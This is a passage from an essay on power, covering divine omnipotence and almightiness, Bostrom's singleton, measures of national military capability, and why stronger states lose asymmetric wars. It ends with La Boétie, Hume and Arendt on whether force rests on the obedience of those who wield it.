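Philosophers of religion have had a similar dispute about a supreme being. If power is capability, its upper limit is being able to do everything, but if power is control, the limit is having power over everything. In *Omnipotence*, Peter Geach called a being that can do everything "omnipotent" and a being that has power over all things "almighty". The Christian creeds use "almighty", which goes back to the Greek *pantokrator*, ruler over all.

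Geach thought Christians must believe that God is almighty but should not believe that God is omnipotent, because nobody had given "God can do everything" a meaning that was both coherent and compatible with their faith. He considered four attempts to give it one.

| God can do a thing if and only if | Geach's objection |
|---|---|
| a meaningful string of words describes it, even a self-contradictory one | We cannot say how a God beyond logic would act, or how he could reveal anything to us |
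| its description is logically consistent | Lying is a consistent feat, and so is making a thing that its maker cannot destroy, but God cannot do everything of this kind |
| it is logically consistent that God does it | God could once have brought it about that a certain woman never lost her virginity, but not after she had lost it |
| it lies in the future, and it is logically possible that God will do it | Once God has promised something, he can no longer bring about a future in which it does not happen |

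Descartes held the most extreme of these positions, that God freely made the truths of logic and arithmetic true. Geach remarked that its defenders can answer any difficulty by saying that an omnipotent God can overcome it, though we cannot see how. He thought this reply was unbeatable but unproductive.

The puzzle of whether an omnipotent being can make a thing it cannot destroy resembles a better-known one, whether it can make a stone too heavy for it to lift. If it can, there could be a stone it cannot lift, and if it can't, there is a stone it cannot make. Geach used the version about destroying because people have made things they could not destroy. Some philosophers had replied that "God cannot make a thing he cannot destroy" just means that God can destroy anything he can make, which does not sound like a limitation. Geach answered that this replaces one claim with another. The original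 claim is about making something that its maker cannot destroy, which human beings can do. Either God cannot do this, or he can, and if he did, there would be something he could not destroy.

Geach worried about the inability to do wrong for a different reason. Christians rely on God's promise to deliver the human race, and their confidence would be misplaced if God could break his word. So God must be unable to break a promise, which almost any adult can do. Geach acknowledged that this argument is addressed to Christians. Someone else could accept that an omnipotent being would be able to lie.

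Geach's almighty God avoids these problems because he does whatever he wills. He never tries to do something and fails, and nobody can deceive or frustrate him. He is also the source of everyone else's power, which they keep only for as long as he wills. Geach infers that "no creature can compete with God in power, even unsuccessfully". No human ruler has had such complete control, since even a king who can defeat a rebel is not the source of the rebel's strength.

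Daniel Kodaj (2019), in *Who is almighty?*, sympathises with Geach's proposal but argues that his explanation of almightiness is not a workable definition. *The Virtue of Understanding God as Almighty* (2025) discusses one obvious difficulty. A being that could will only three things, and succeeded in all three, would do whatever it willed, yet nobody would call it almighty.

Kodaj's repair, which the 2025 article quotes and builds on, defines almightiness as a power over powers. An almighty being can determine what concrete things are like and what they can do. It can grant or take away any power a thing might have lacked, and create and destroy such things at will. Kodaj compares someone who can paint, sing, dance and excel at sports with someone who decides whether other people can do any of these. He thinks religious people who care about God's power care about God's influence over their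 lives, not God's versatility.

On this definition, the puzzles lose most of their force. An almighty being may be unable to make a stone that it cannot lift, but only because it could always change the stone's weight, which is hardly a weakness in its power over stones. It may also be unable to lie, yet still decide what everyone else can do. *The Virtue of Understanding God as Almighty* gives a simpler answer about the stone: God need never want to make one, so nothing follows from his not doing so. This is less convincing, because the being with three wishes could excuse everything it failed to do in the same way.

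Control and capability are still related under this definition, however. Kodaj's being could produce a cure for any disease by giving somebody the power to cure it, or by removing the disease's power to harm. The being differs from a merely versatile one in that its abilities concern what other things can do.

### Maximal power

Other philosophers prefer to keep the word "omnipotent" but not define it as the ability to do everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* defines it as maximal power, meaning that no being could have more overall power than an omnipotent one. Such a being need not be able to do everything a weaker being can. If Ann can do one thing that Beth cannot, Beth may still be more powerful, because she may be able to do many things that Ann cannot.

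One case is Plato's free decision to write a dialogue. According to the libertarian theory of free will, the decision is free only if nothing outside Plato causes it. If the theory is true, Plato can bring about this decision but an omnipotent being cannot. A more contrived case is the state of affairs in which a snowflake falls and no omnipotent being ever exists. Anyone who makes a snowflake fall in a world without omnipotent beings brings this about, but an omnipotent being could not.

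Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz try to define omnipotence so that these cases do not count against it. Roughly, an omnipotent being must be able to bring about anything that some agent could bring about, provided that it could happen, stop happening and happen again any number of times. Each part of a complex state of affairs must also be repeatable in this way and something that some agent could bring about. A ball rolling for seven seconds meets these conditions, but Parmenides giving his first lecture does not, since he can only do that once. Excluding the first lecture limits the omnipotent being very little, because it can still get Parmenides to lecture at a time when he has never lectured before.

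Their approach also solves the puzzle of whether an omnipotent being can make a stone that it cannot move. If a being is omnipotent by its nature, it cannot exist without being omnipotent, so a stone that it cannot move is as impossible as a shapeless cube, and being unable to make one is no lack of power. If a being merely happens to be omnipotent, it can make a huge stone, move it, and then give up its omnipotence so that it can no longer move the stone.

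Philosophers disagree about whether being able to give up power in this way is itself a power. Dean Zimmerman and Richard Swinburne think an omnipotent being should be able to limit its own power, but Lebens (2023), in *Omnipotence*, is inclined to think the opposite, since this ability is a vulnerability. On the capability view, being able to abdicate is one more thing a ruler can do, but someone who cares about how secure the ruler's control is will see it as a weakness.

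Flint and Freddoso (1983), in *Maximal Power*, agree with Geach that being almighty and being omnipotent are different properties, but argue that God can have both. They also explain why no one could be omnipotent without a great deal of control. We judge people's power largely by how well they can influence the free actions of others, for example by commanding, persuading or informing them, or by restricting their options. A mother can get her son to choose Rice Krispies freely by offering him only those and the Raisin Bran he hates. She does not cause his decision, but she puts him in a situation where he will make it. Flint and Freddoso call this weak actualization and hold that maximal power must include as much of it as possible. Critics doubt that there is any fact about what someone would freely choose in a given situation if nothing settles the choice in advance. Even so, people do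 judge power in the way Flint and Freddoso describe, and this gives control over people a large place in any plausible measure of capability.

Overall power is harder to compare than the definition suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that God would be more powerful than a human wrongdoer because God could bring about many more states of affairs. But if each could bring about infinitely many, for instance by putting a pebble in any of infinitely many slightly different positions, it is not obvious what "more" means. Russell had the same problem counting an artist's achievements.

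Two omnipotent beings would also get in each other's way. Suppose one tries to move a feather while the other tries to keep it still. The encyclopedia entry argues that neither would affect the feather, so one would be powerless to move it and the other powerless to keep it still. Since an omnipotent being cannot be powerless over a feather, there cannot be two such beings. The feather must either move or stay where it is, so one of the two will get the result it wanted. But if its efforts made no difference, that is luck in Barry's sense.

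The entry holds that power is ability plus opportunity, and that nothing could prevent an omnipotent being from using its power if it tried. This is its reply to the possible objection that both beings keep their ability and only lack an opportunity to use it. Swinburne believes that several omnipotent beings could coexist. One could defend this by supposing that they know everything and are morally perfect, so they never try to do incompatible things. But morality presumably doesn't settle whether a feather should move, and two perfect beings might still differ about that.

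If the argument is sound, it is the strongest support that theology offers for the control view. Even a being with the greatest possible abilities would not have maximal power if an equal could block it. But the being only needs to have no effective rival, and it would meet that requirement even if it existed alone, with no subjects.

### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

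Many arrangements could meet this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. A singleton does not have to control everything its inhabitants do. It could contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that hardly anyone noticed it. Bostrom would also count a moral code as an agency if everyone adopted it and it co-ordinated their behaviour well enough. Lukes would presumably not count it unless its followers could act together as an agent.

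Supremacy of this kind depends on who else is within reach. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were close enough to interfere with it.

It is not obvious whether Bostrom's definition of a singleton describes a form of control or a special kind of capability. Suppose a medieval emperor had ruled the entire human race and could put down any rebellion. He would seem to have been a singleton, or at least the head of one. A modern country with stronger neighbours is not a singleton, although it can treat diseases that would have killed him and could defeat his armies in a day. If he was one, then being a singleton depends on an agent's position among the other agents it can meet, and we can infer little from it about how much the agent can do.

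However, Bostrom's definition refers to any threats to the singleton's existence. The emperor meets this condition if only rivals and rebels count as threats, but not if we include a plague that could wipe out his court and armies, because he has no way to prevent it. On the broader reading, a singleton would need a lot of knowledge and technology as well as obedience. On either reading, both abilities in the definition are abilities to bring about or prevent certain outcomes, so a singleton has a special kind of capability, one that protects whatever other capabilities it has.

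Bostrom gives another reason to think that control adds to capability. He argues that the property all singletons share is the ability to solve global co-ordination problems. In an arms race, each state can disarm itself, but no state can bring about general disarmament, and they all pay for their weapons even if there is never a war. A single agency in charge of all their territory, factories and people could end the race, although it would have no more resources than the states had between them.

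Control can also reduce what a world is able to do. Bostrom points out that when one state among many stagnates, others may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and it may pick up technology from its neighbours. A stagnant singleton has no neighbours to learn from. It could remain supreme indefinitely while achieving less than a divided world would have, and on the capability view that would count against it.

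### A ruler without a cure and an inventor in a cell

Suppose an epidemic is spreading through a country whose ruler everyone obeys completely. She can't stop it, because none of the doctors she knows of has a cure. An inventor has worked out how to make one, but he is in a cell and can't tell anyone. Which of them is more powerful depends on how power is defined.

| What we measure | The ruler | The inventor |
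|---|---|---|
| Capability across a range of circumstances (ability) | Can do a great deal through her subjects, but not cure the disease | Can cure the disease |
| Capability as things stand (ableness) | Can do a great deal through her subjects, but not cure the disease | Can do almost nothing |
| Control over other people | Complete | None |
| Control over what happens in the country | Extensive, but not over the epidemic | None |

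The ruler rightly ranks above the inventor on most of these measures. She can build roads, move armies and close the ports, while he is better than her at only one thing. If she found out about him, she could remove even that advantage by having him released and ordering him to make the cure, without learning any medicine herself. But her orders can only be carried out if somebody in the country is able to do what she asks. If the inventor had died in his cell, her subjects' obedience would not have helped her, just as it did not help Louis XV.

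The inventor is the awkward case for the capability view, because it is strange to tell a man who cannot leave his cell that he has the power to end an epidemic. A defender of the view can avoid this by measuring ableness, or by adopting the principle that power is ability plus opportunity. The inventor then loses his power when the guard locks the door and regains it when the guard opens it, although he has not changed. This is a small drawback, since we say much the same about someone whose bank has frozen their account.

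The control view correctly counts the inventor as powerless, since he controls nobody. But it also counts him as equal to a second prisoner who knows no medicine. By this measure, the two men would still be equal on the day after their release if nobody had yet listened to either of them, even though the inventor could now cure the sick. Similarly, suppose that a neighbouring ruler has equally obedient subjects, and that her doctors can cure the disease. The two rulers have the same control over people, but it is hard to believe that they have the same power.

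A defender of the control view could say that the second ruler has more control over what happens in her country because she controls the disease. This gives the right answer, but a disease cannot obey or refuse, so control over it is just capability, like the solitary agent's control over its universe. The control view can therefore deal with the two rulers only by giving up what distinguishes it from the capability view. The capability view can deal with the inventor and remain a view about what agents can bring about, so the ruler without a cure is a more serious problem for the control view than the inventor is for the capability view.

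Control is still the better guide when two agents want incompatible things. If the inventor wants to leave and the ruler wants him to stay, he will stay, however much he knows. But he stays because the door is locked and the guards would use violence to stop him. His obedience has little to do with it, since he would leave if he could.

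## The case that armed force decides, and how well it predicts who prevails

A locked door and armed guards keep the inventor in his cell, and a realist would say that most power depends on similar force. Suppose a tenant stops paying rent. His landlord goes to court and wins, but the tenant ignores the judgment, so the court sends bailiffs. If he bars the door, the police will break it down, and if he has enough armed friends to drive off the police, the government can send troops. If he can drive off the troops too, he keeps the house, and the landlord's title is worthless. Few rent disputes reach the point of force, but both sides know roughly what would happen if theirs did, and this affects what they settle for.

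### Force as the last resort

The realist applies the tenant example to every kind of power. Kevin Systrom's fortune is useful to him because courts and police would stop others from taking it. A priest can influence his congregation only while nobody closes the church. Whoever would win a fight over the fortune or the church could take it, destroy it, or let its holder keep it on conditions. The realist concludes that everyone else has only as much power as the likely winner allows, and that the winner has this control even without fighting.

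*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) describes the simple version of realism, which starts from the fact that no higher authority can regulate states. Since every state can do some harm to the others, each tries to become relatively stronger, because strength can deter an attack, frighten another state into concessions or defeat it in war.

John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), defined power largely in military terms because he took force to be the *ultima ratio*, or last resort, of international politics. He counted wealth and population as latent power, the raw material from which a state can build an army. He refused to define power by outcomes, because then nobody could say which side was stronger until the war was over. Strategy, resolve or even the weather might help the weaker side win, and he thought North Vietnam was the weaker side when it beat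 the United States.

This is a sensible way to define military strength, but the claim about ultimate power is about who would win, and Mearsheimer measures what each side has. If the side with more can lose, the realist has to choose whether ultimate power belongs to the side that would win or to the side with the stronger army. The first view is plausible, but we may have no way to identify the winner in advance. The second is riskier because we can check how often the stronger army wins.

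Readers discussing *Three Notions of “Power”* had a similar argument about life inside a society. Wentworth answered the claim that dominance underlies defence, law and taxation by comparing hierarchies with markets. In a hierarchy, the people at the top must keep track of everything, so work in a large company is always held up waiting for a few executives' attention. In a market, prices give people the information and incentives they need, as long as the work can be split into standard products that buyers can check. He therefore expects highly capable agents to rely less on dominance.

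A realist can accept all of this, because however well a market produces grain, anyone with enough force can still take it. One commenter argued that governments less focused on dominance would lose to governments more focused on it. The reply was that autocracies cannot compete industrially with market economies, and that an industrial lead becomes a military one with moderate time and investment. That may be true, but it concedes much to the realist, since it defends markets on the ground that they win wars.

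The commenters also disagreed about why slavery ended. One said that paid labour and machines had become more efficient, so owning people was no longer profitable. Another said that Britain and the Northern United States outlawed slavery and that governments still enforce the ban. Both could be right, since economic change may explain why some governments turned against slavery, while force explains why American slaveholders, who still supported it, gave it up after losing a war. But the Union army would not have ended slavery if its government had wanted to keep it, so we cannot predict what the winner of a war will do just by knowing who will win.

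The fact that law and trade depend on force also does not prove that force is the ultimate power. Armies depend on food, so farmers could make the same claim for themselves. The realist's best answer is that soldiers can seize grain from a village, whereas the villagers cannot use grain to seize the soldiers' guns. The villagers could sell the grain to buy guns, as one of Wentworth's readers pointed out, but only before the soldiers arrived. So the argument depends on how reliably armed people can get what they want from everyone else.

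### How political scientists measure strength

The usual data on this come from the Correlates of War project, whose records of states and wars go back to 1816. Its Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each component, we divide the state's figure by the total for all states. If the six shares are s₁ to s₆, then:

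CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆)/6

The capability ratio compares two states, A and B:

Capability ratio of A = CINC(A)/[CINC(A) + CINC(B)]

If A has 6 per cent of the world's capabilities on average and B has 2 per cent, A's ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 0.5 means the two are equally strong.

Only two of the six components measure armed forces, and they count every soldier on the payroll, including any who would refuse to fight. The other four are closer to Mearsheimer's latent power. The average also gives 1 per cent of the world's steel the same weight as 1 per cent of its soldiers, although there is no particular reason to think they contribute equally to winning.

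A state's score also depends on which other states exist. Suppose the index had only two components, population and steel output. A has 10 per cent of the world's population and 2 per cent of its steel, and B has 4 per cent of the population and 8 per cent of the steel. Both average 6 per cent, so A's ratio is 0.5. If newly independent colonies then enter the data, doubling the total population but adding no steel, A's average drops to 3.5 per cent and B's to 5 per cent. A's ratio falls to 0.41, although neither country's population or steel output has changed.

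The quality of the figures also varies. Researchers have traced 95 per cent of the energy data to identifiable sources, but only 44 per cent of the iron and steel data directly. The two military components have no quality codes.

Before CINC, some researchers used gross domestic product (GDP), because a large economy can pay for a large army. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a more recent alternative, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. They subtract from GDP the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive, since a government cannot spend that money on its army.

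### Whether the stronger side usually prevails

The capability ratio is a very poor predictor of the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale wars. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found it "barely better than random guessing". Part of the difficulty is that most of these disputes end without a winner. If 80 in 100 were stalemates, someone who knew nothing about the states involved would be right 80 times by always guessing stalemate. To improve on that, a useful measure of power would have to indicate when one side will win, as well as which side.

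Carroll and Kenkel then built a new measure from the same data, using machine learning to search past disputes for combinations of capabilities that a simple average cannot capture. For example, a million soldiers may be worth much more to a country that can make steel and fuel its lorries. The new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio.

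This supports the realist's case. The new score uses the same material components as the ratio, so much of the ratio's failure must come from how it combines them. But a tenfold improvement can still be small when the ratio was barely better than guessing. If the ratio removed 1 per cent of the error from a set of guesses, a measure ten times as good would remove only 10 per cent.

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, instead blames the use of gross indicators such as population and GDP, which count a country's assets without its liabilities. A large population can produce a lot, but it also consumes a lot. Beckley therefore subtracts what a country uses up in production, what it spends on keeping its people alive and well, and what it spends on policing and defending itself. Only the remainder is available for competing with other states. Historical data on these costs are patchy,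 so he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a proxy.

Two imaginary countries illustrate the difference.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 200 million | 20 million |
| GDP per head | $500 | $4,000 |
| GDP | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| GDP left if survival costs $400 a head | $20 billion | $72 billion |
| GDP × GDP per head, with A set at 1 | 1 | 6.4 |

A is bigger on both gross indicators, but it spends nearly everything it produces on keeping its people alive. B has more than three times as much left over, and on Beckley's proxy it is more than six times as powerful. The proxy is GDP squared divided by population, so of two countries with the same GDP, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. The rule is crude, but it avoids the serious error of ranking nineteenth-century China above Britain. China had the larger economy at the time of the First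 Opium War and lost badly. Beckley tested his measure on long rivalries between great powers and on a large set of wars and disputes, and it identified the winners more often than GDP or CINC did.

However, the success of Beckley's measure only partly supports the view that armed force is the ultimate power. A rich country without an army would score well on it. A realist can say that wealth predicts victory because it buys better weapons and training, while a defender of the capability view can say that rich countries are better at most things, including fighting. We cannot tell from the outcomes of wars which explanation is right. Mark Souva's measure of material military power is closer to what the realist needs, because it is based on states' weapons rather than their steel, energy or people.

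Even good measures of national resources leave out much of what matters in a particular war. *Deficiency of Disparity* criticises power transition theory, which explains competition between rising and declining states, for relying on CINC and GDP to predict specific conflicts. It attributes the outcomes of its cases, which include the Russo-Japanese War, Afghanistan and Ukraine, to factors such as doctrine, readiness and the ability to move forces to the fighting. Adding these factors to the measure of strength would raise the same problem as counting North Vietnamese stubbornness as a resource.

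### When the weak win

If military strength decides who prevails, its effect should be most obvious when the two sides are very unequal. Arreguín-Toft studied such wars from 1800 to 1998. He multiplied each side's armed forces by its population, halved the stronger side's result because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The stronger side won about 70 per cent of these wars.

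The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a reading note on the book developed from the article, gives the win rates by period. The last column comes from the article and shows the share of conflicts in which the two sides used opposite kinds of strategy.

| Period | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side | Opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
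| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 22.2% |

By the second half of the twentieth century, an advantage of at least five to one predicted the winner no better than a coin toss. One reason not to take this literally is that Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished conflicts as losses for the stronger side. That makes sense if the stronger side was trying to change something, but it does not mean that the weaker side got what it wanted.

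He also measures strength by number of people. His list treats the Second Opium War, the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 and the Russo-Japanese War as defeats for the stronger side, so he must rank China above Britain and France in the first of these. Beckley would not be surprised by any of these results. Some of the apparent victories of the weak are victories of small, rich or well-organised states over large, poor ones, and they count against this measure of strength more than against the idea that strength wins.

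Many of the others were guerrilla wars, which are harder for the realist to explain away. Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is based on the difference between direct and indirect strategies. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or resisting its army, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, avoiding battle and wearing the enemy down until it gives up. The stronger side uses what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by harming civilians.

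If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side can use its full advantage and should win quickly. It can make little use of that advantage if the two approaches are opposite. An armoured division cannot destroy an army that refuses to meet it, and bombing cities may only make their inhabitants more determined. The war drags on, and governments that promised a quick victory have to escalate or look incompetent.

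The evidence fits this fairly well. Stronger sides won 76 per cent of the conflicts in which both sides used the same approach, but only 37 per cent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Conflicts with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69.

But strategy explains much less of the long-term trend than Arreguín-Toft suggests. If stronger sides had always won 76 per cent of conflicts in which both sides used the same kind of strategy and 37 per cent of those in which they used opposite kinds, the rise in opposite strategies from 5.9 to 22.2 per cent would have lowered their overall win rate by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by 39. The article and the book use slightly different lists of wars, but that cannot account for such a large gap. Something besides the mix of strategies must have made weaker sides more successful. Arreguín-Toft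 mentions three rival explanations: more of the stronger sides were democracies, which supposedly fight less well than authoritarian states; modern small arms spread; and nationalism rose, making people more willing to die rather than live under foreign rule.

It would also be hard to use Arreguín-Toft's theory to predict the outcome of a war at its start. In 29 of the 173 conflicts he classified, the strategies changed during the war, and he classified the whole war by the strategies the two sides were using at the end. In the South African War of 1899–1902, Britain recovered from early defeats to beat the Boers' main forces and take their capitals in 1900. The Boers turned to guerrilla warfare, and Britain responded by putting civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. Arreguín-Toft counts this as a war in which both sides used the same approach,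 because they were doing so when it ended. A strong state that keeps changing its strategy until one works will therefore tend to appear in the data with the strategy that worked.

The political scientist Andrew Mack had proposed a different explanation in 1975, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. He argued that the weaker side is fighting for survival, while the stronger side could lose and carry on much as before. The stronger side's public, or rival members of its elite if it is a dictatorship, will therefore eventually force it to stop, even if its army is undefeated. For Mack, this difference in stakes follows from the difference in power, because a stronger state has less to fear from a small opponent and so will put up with less to win.

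Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often believe they have a lot at stake. Britain fought two small Boer republics because it thought its empire depended on India, India depended on the sea route round the Cape, and the Cape would be unsafe if the republics acted independently. He adds that Mack's theory does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weak states have won more often over time even though the difference in power has stayed large.

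These are good objections to deriving stakes from power, but not to the idea that stakes matter. If we estimated separately how much each side cared about winning, we might still find that the more committed side tended to outlast the other. Arreguín-Toft keeps a version of this idea in his own theory, in which an unexpected delay gives war-weariness time to take effect. Either explanation is awkward for the realist, because it relies on patience, which is not a form of armed force.

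### Vietnam

In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Including allies, Arreguín-Toft puts the American advantage at 53 to 1, even after halving the American total. The United States mainly wanted to secure a viable, independent and non-communist South Vietnam. American troops left in 1973 without achieving this, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

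American forces did well when they fought the kind of war they had trained for. They were so effective in pitched battles against the North Vietnamese army and the main units of the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in the South, that the North's leaders concluded such battles nearly always destroyed their own units. The North shifted more resources to guerrilla warfare, and its regular troops learned to get so close to the Americans that aircraft and artillery could not fire without hitting both sides.

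The bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968 went much worse. It was meant to hurt North Vietnam enough to make it stop supporting the insurgency. According to Arreguín-Toft, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported that the destroyed targets had no military value. The North Vietnamese feared and hated the bombing but never considered changing their aims because of it. McNamara concluded in 1967 that enough bombing might make them give in, but that it would be close to genocide.

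American results in the guerrilla war in the South were more mixed. American units searched for insurgents and relied on artillery and air strikes when they found them, which killed civilians and turned others against the Americans. The Marines had more success with small teams that lived in villages alongside local militia and gradually extended their patrols, but this was slow. The Phoenix programme, which targeted Vietcong leaders for assassination, badly damaged the Vietcong's organisation. Arreguín-Toft judges that the United States had defeated the North militarily by 1969, yet the war went on for another four years because the North was willing to wait for the American public to lose patience.

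Mack's theory seems to fit this ending, since public opinion did force the withdrawal, but Arreguín-Toft disagrees about the reasons. American leaders came to think that their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam, which gave them a large stake in the war. They limited it because they feared that China would intervene and start a third world war. He attributes the North's resolve to nationalism and anger at the bombing rather than to a fear of being wiped out.

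The fear of China gives realists a reasonable defence. If Chinese armed force kept the United States from doing more, then force still set the limits, though not only the force of the two main combatants. Realists can also argue that the United States could have destroyed North Vietnam entirely, so the North survived only because the Americans let it. Both points may be true, but neither destroying the North nor fighting China would have produced the stable government in Saigon that the United States wanted.

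### Destroying, seizing and making people comply

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Brute force depends on being stronger than whatever is in the way, while coercion depends on what the other side values and expects. A threat of pain works only if the other side believes that the pain will follow if they refuse and stop if they give in, and if giving in is less bad for them than the pain.

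Brute force includes both destroying things and seizing them, and we should also distinguish these. An army only has to reach a bridge with a bomb to destroy it, but to seize it, the army has to keep soldiers there and defend them. If the army wants people to repair the bridge and run trains across it every day, it needs their co-operation. The ruler in the last section can have the inventor shot or seize his notebooks. But if the notebooks leave out a step, she needs him to make the cure, and since she knows no medicine, she may not notice if he does it badly.

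In several of Arreguín-Toft's cases, it matters whether the stronger side only needs to stop resistance or also wants to govern. When the Russian empire fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859, the tribes repeatedly ambushed its columns in the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down the forests and used heavy guns to destroy the mountain strongholds. This was enough because they mainly needed resistance to stop. In 1957 the French army quickly defeated the insurgents in Algiers by using torture, but France wanted to go on governing Algeria. News of the torture increased French opposition to the war and resistance among Algerians, and France gave up the country within a few years.

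Who counts as the winner may also depend on when we judge the outcome. In his book, Arreguín-Toft set out to explain how the United States won in Afghanistan in a few months in 2002, when the Soviet Union had lost there after a decade. The Americans had driven the Taliban from power quickly, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, after nearly twenty years of fighting.

A more recent example is the American air campaign of 2025 against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea over the war in Gaza. On 15 March, President Trump promised "overwhelming lethal force" until the United States achieved its objective of ending the attacks and restoring free passage for shipping. A few days later he said the Houthis would be completely annihilated. On 6 May, after more than seven weeks of strikes, he announced they had capitulated.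 Oman, which had mediated, described a ceasefire in which neither side would attack the other, with American vessels included. The Houthis kept firing missiles at Israel, and in July they sank two Greek-operated cargo ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*.

The United States, with an enormous military advantage, got the Houthis to promise to stop attacking American ships. It did not annihilate them, and shipping in general was still unsafe two months later. The coercion partly succeeded, but on the demand that was easiest for the Houthis to accept. They could meet it and continue their campaign against Israel, which was what they cared about.

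All this suggests a weaker claim that the realist can defend quite well. The side with much stronger forces can usually stop others from keeping a particular building, army or government, at least for a while. That is a large power over what other people can do, like the town's power to close the pass. But the stronger side may still be unable to get people to do what it wants, which it needs for many purposes, such as governing a country or producing a cure.

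### Disputes that never become wars

The statistics on wars and disputes may underestimate how much force achieves, because they leave out cases in which one side gave in without a fight. If both sides know who would win a war, the expected loser can avoid casualties by conceding in advance. Those who do fight often disagree about their chances or have some advantage that the index doesn't measure. A weak people with mountains to hide in and a friendly country across the border is more likely to resist a great power than one living on an open plain. The record since 1950 therefore doesn't show that half of all weak states could defy a strong one.

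Suppose a stronger state wants something from a weaker one in 1,000 cases. In 900 of them the weaker state gives way without a fight, and in the other 100 they go to war and each side wins half. A researcher who looks only at the wars will conclude that strength makes no difference, even though the stronger state gets what it wants in 95 per cent of all cases.

But the realist cannot assume that the missing cases are like this, because stronger states also drop demands, or never make them, when they expect the other side to resist. If that happened in 400 of the 900 peaceful cases, the stronger state gets its way only 55 per cent of the time. The wars are the same in both versions, so we cannot use data on wars to judge which is closer to the truth.

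Researchers also cannot easily correct for the missing cases, because they do not agree on how disputes begin. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on whether states are more likely to get into militarised disputes when they are evenly matched or when one is much stronger. It argues that people forget the loss-of-strength gradient, which is the tendency of a state's military power to weaken with distance from home. The choice of measure also matters. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues using their own new score, their conclusion contradicted the original.

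## Who commands the force

CINC counts every soldier on the payroll, which causes little trouble if both armies in a war are obedient. But any ruler who gives a dangerous order has to consider whether the soldiers will carry it out. A ruler can personally fire only one rifle, and the rest of the weapons are in the hands of other people, who could refuse to use them or use them on the ruler.

### Outnumbered by the guards

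Étienne de la Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* as a student in the mid-sixteenth century. In it he asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". He did not think the tyrant's guards were the explanation. Archers at a palace gate keep out unarmed poor people but not armed plotters, and he claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

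La Boétie argued that a tyrant's power rests on a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand who govern the provinces and handle the money. The chain eventually takes in millions. Nobody in it has to love the tyrant, as long as each person expects to lose if the tyrant falls.

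Two centuries later, Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". If force means the ability to win a fight, the premise is false, because a hundred men with machine guns are stronger than an unarmed crowd of ten thousand. Hume more or less conceded this, allowing that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, against their will. But he held that the sultan must have led his mamluks, who were slave soldiers, by their opinion, as the emperor must have led his praetorian guard. This narrower claim is hard to deny, because the sultan could not overpower the mamluks himself, and he would have to lead any other troops he used against them by their opinion too.

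Opinion in this sense does not require approval. Hume thought all governments rest on beliefs about the public interest, the right to rule and the right to property. He treated fear and the hope of reward as secondary, because they work only for a ruler who already has some authority. A tyrant can do little with his own physical strength, and Hume said that any further power he has must depend on our opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". A regime could therefore survive even if every guard disliked it. Each guard obeys because he expects the others to obey and to punish him, perhaps by shooting him, if he stops alone, even though they could all safely stop together.

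### Power and violence

In *On Violence* (1969), Hannah Arendt distinguished power, which she defined as acting in concert, from violence, which relies on instruments that multiply their user's strength. A ruler who is "in power" depends on the support of a number of people. Arendt described the extreme form of power as all against one, and the extreme form of violence as one against all.

Arendt's main evidence comes from revolutions. Governments have always had much better weapons than their citizens, so nobody would ever overthrow a government if weapons decided the outcome. She argued that this superiority lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. *On Violence* and her essay from the same year, *Reflections on Violence*, also discuss the French crisis of 1968, when President de Gaulle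 went to see General Massu and other commanders during the student revolt and won their support by making concessions. She remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

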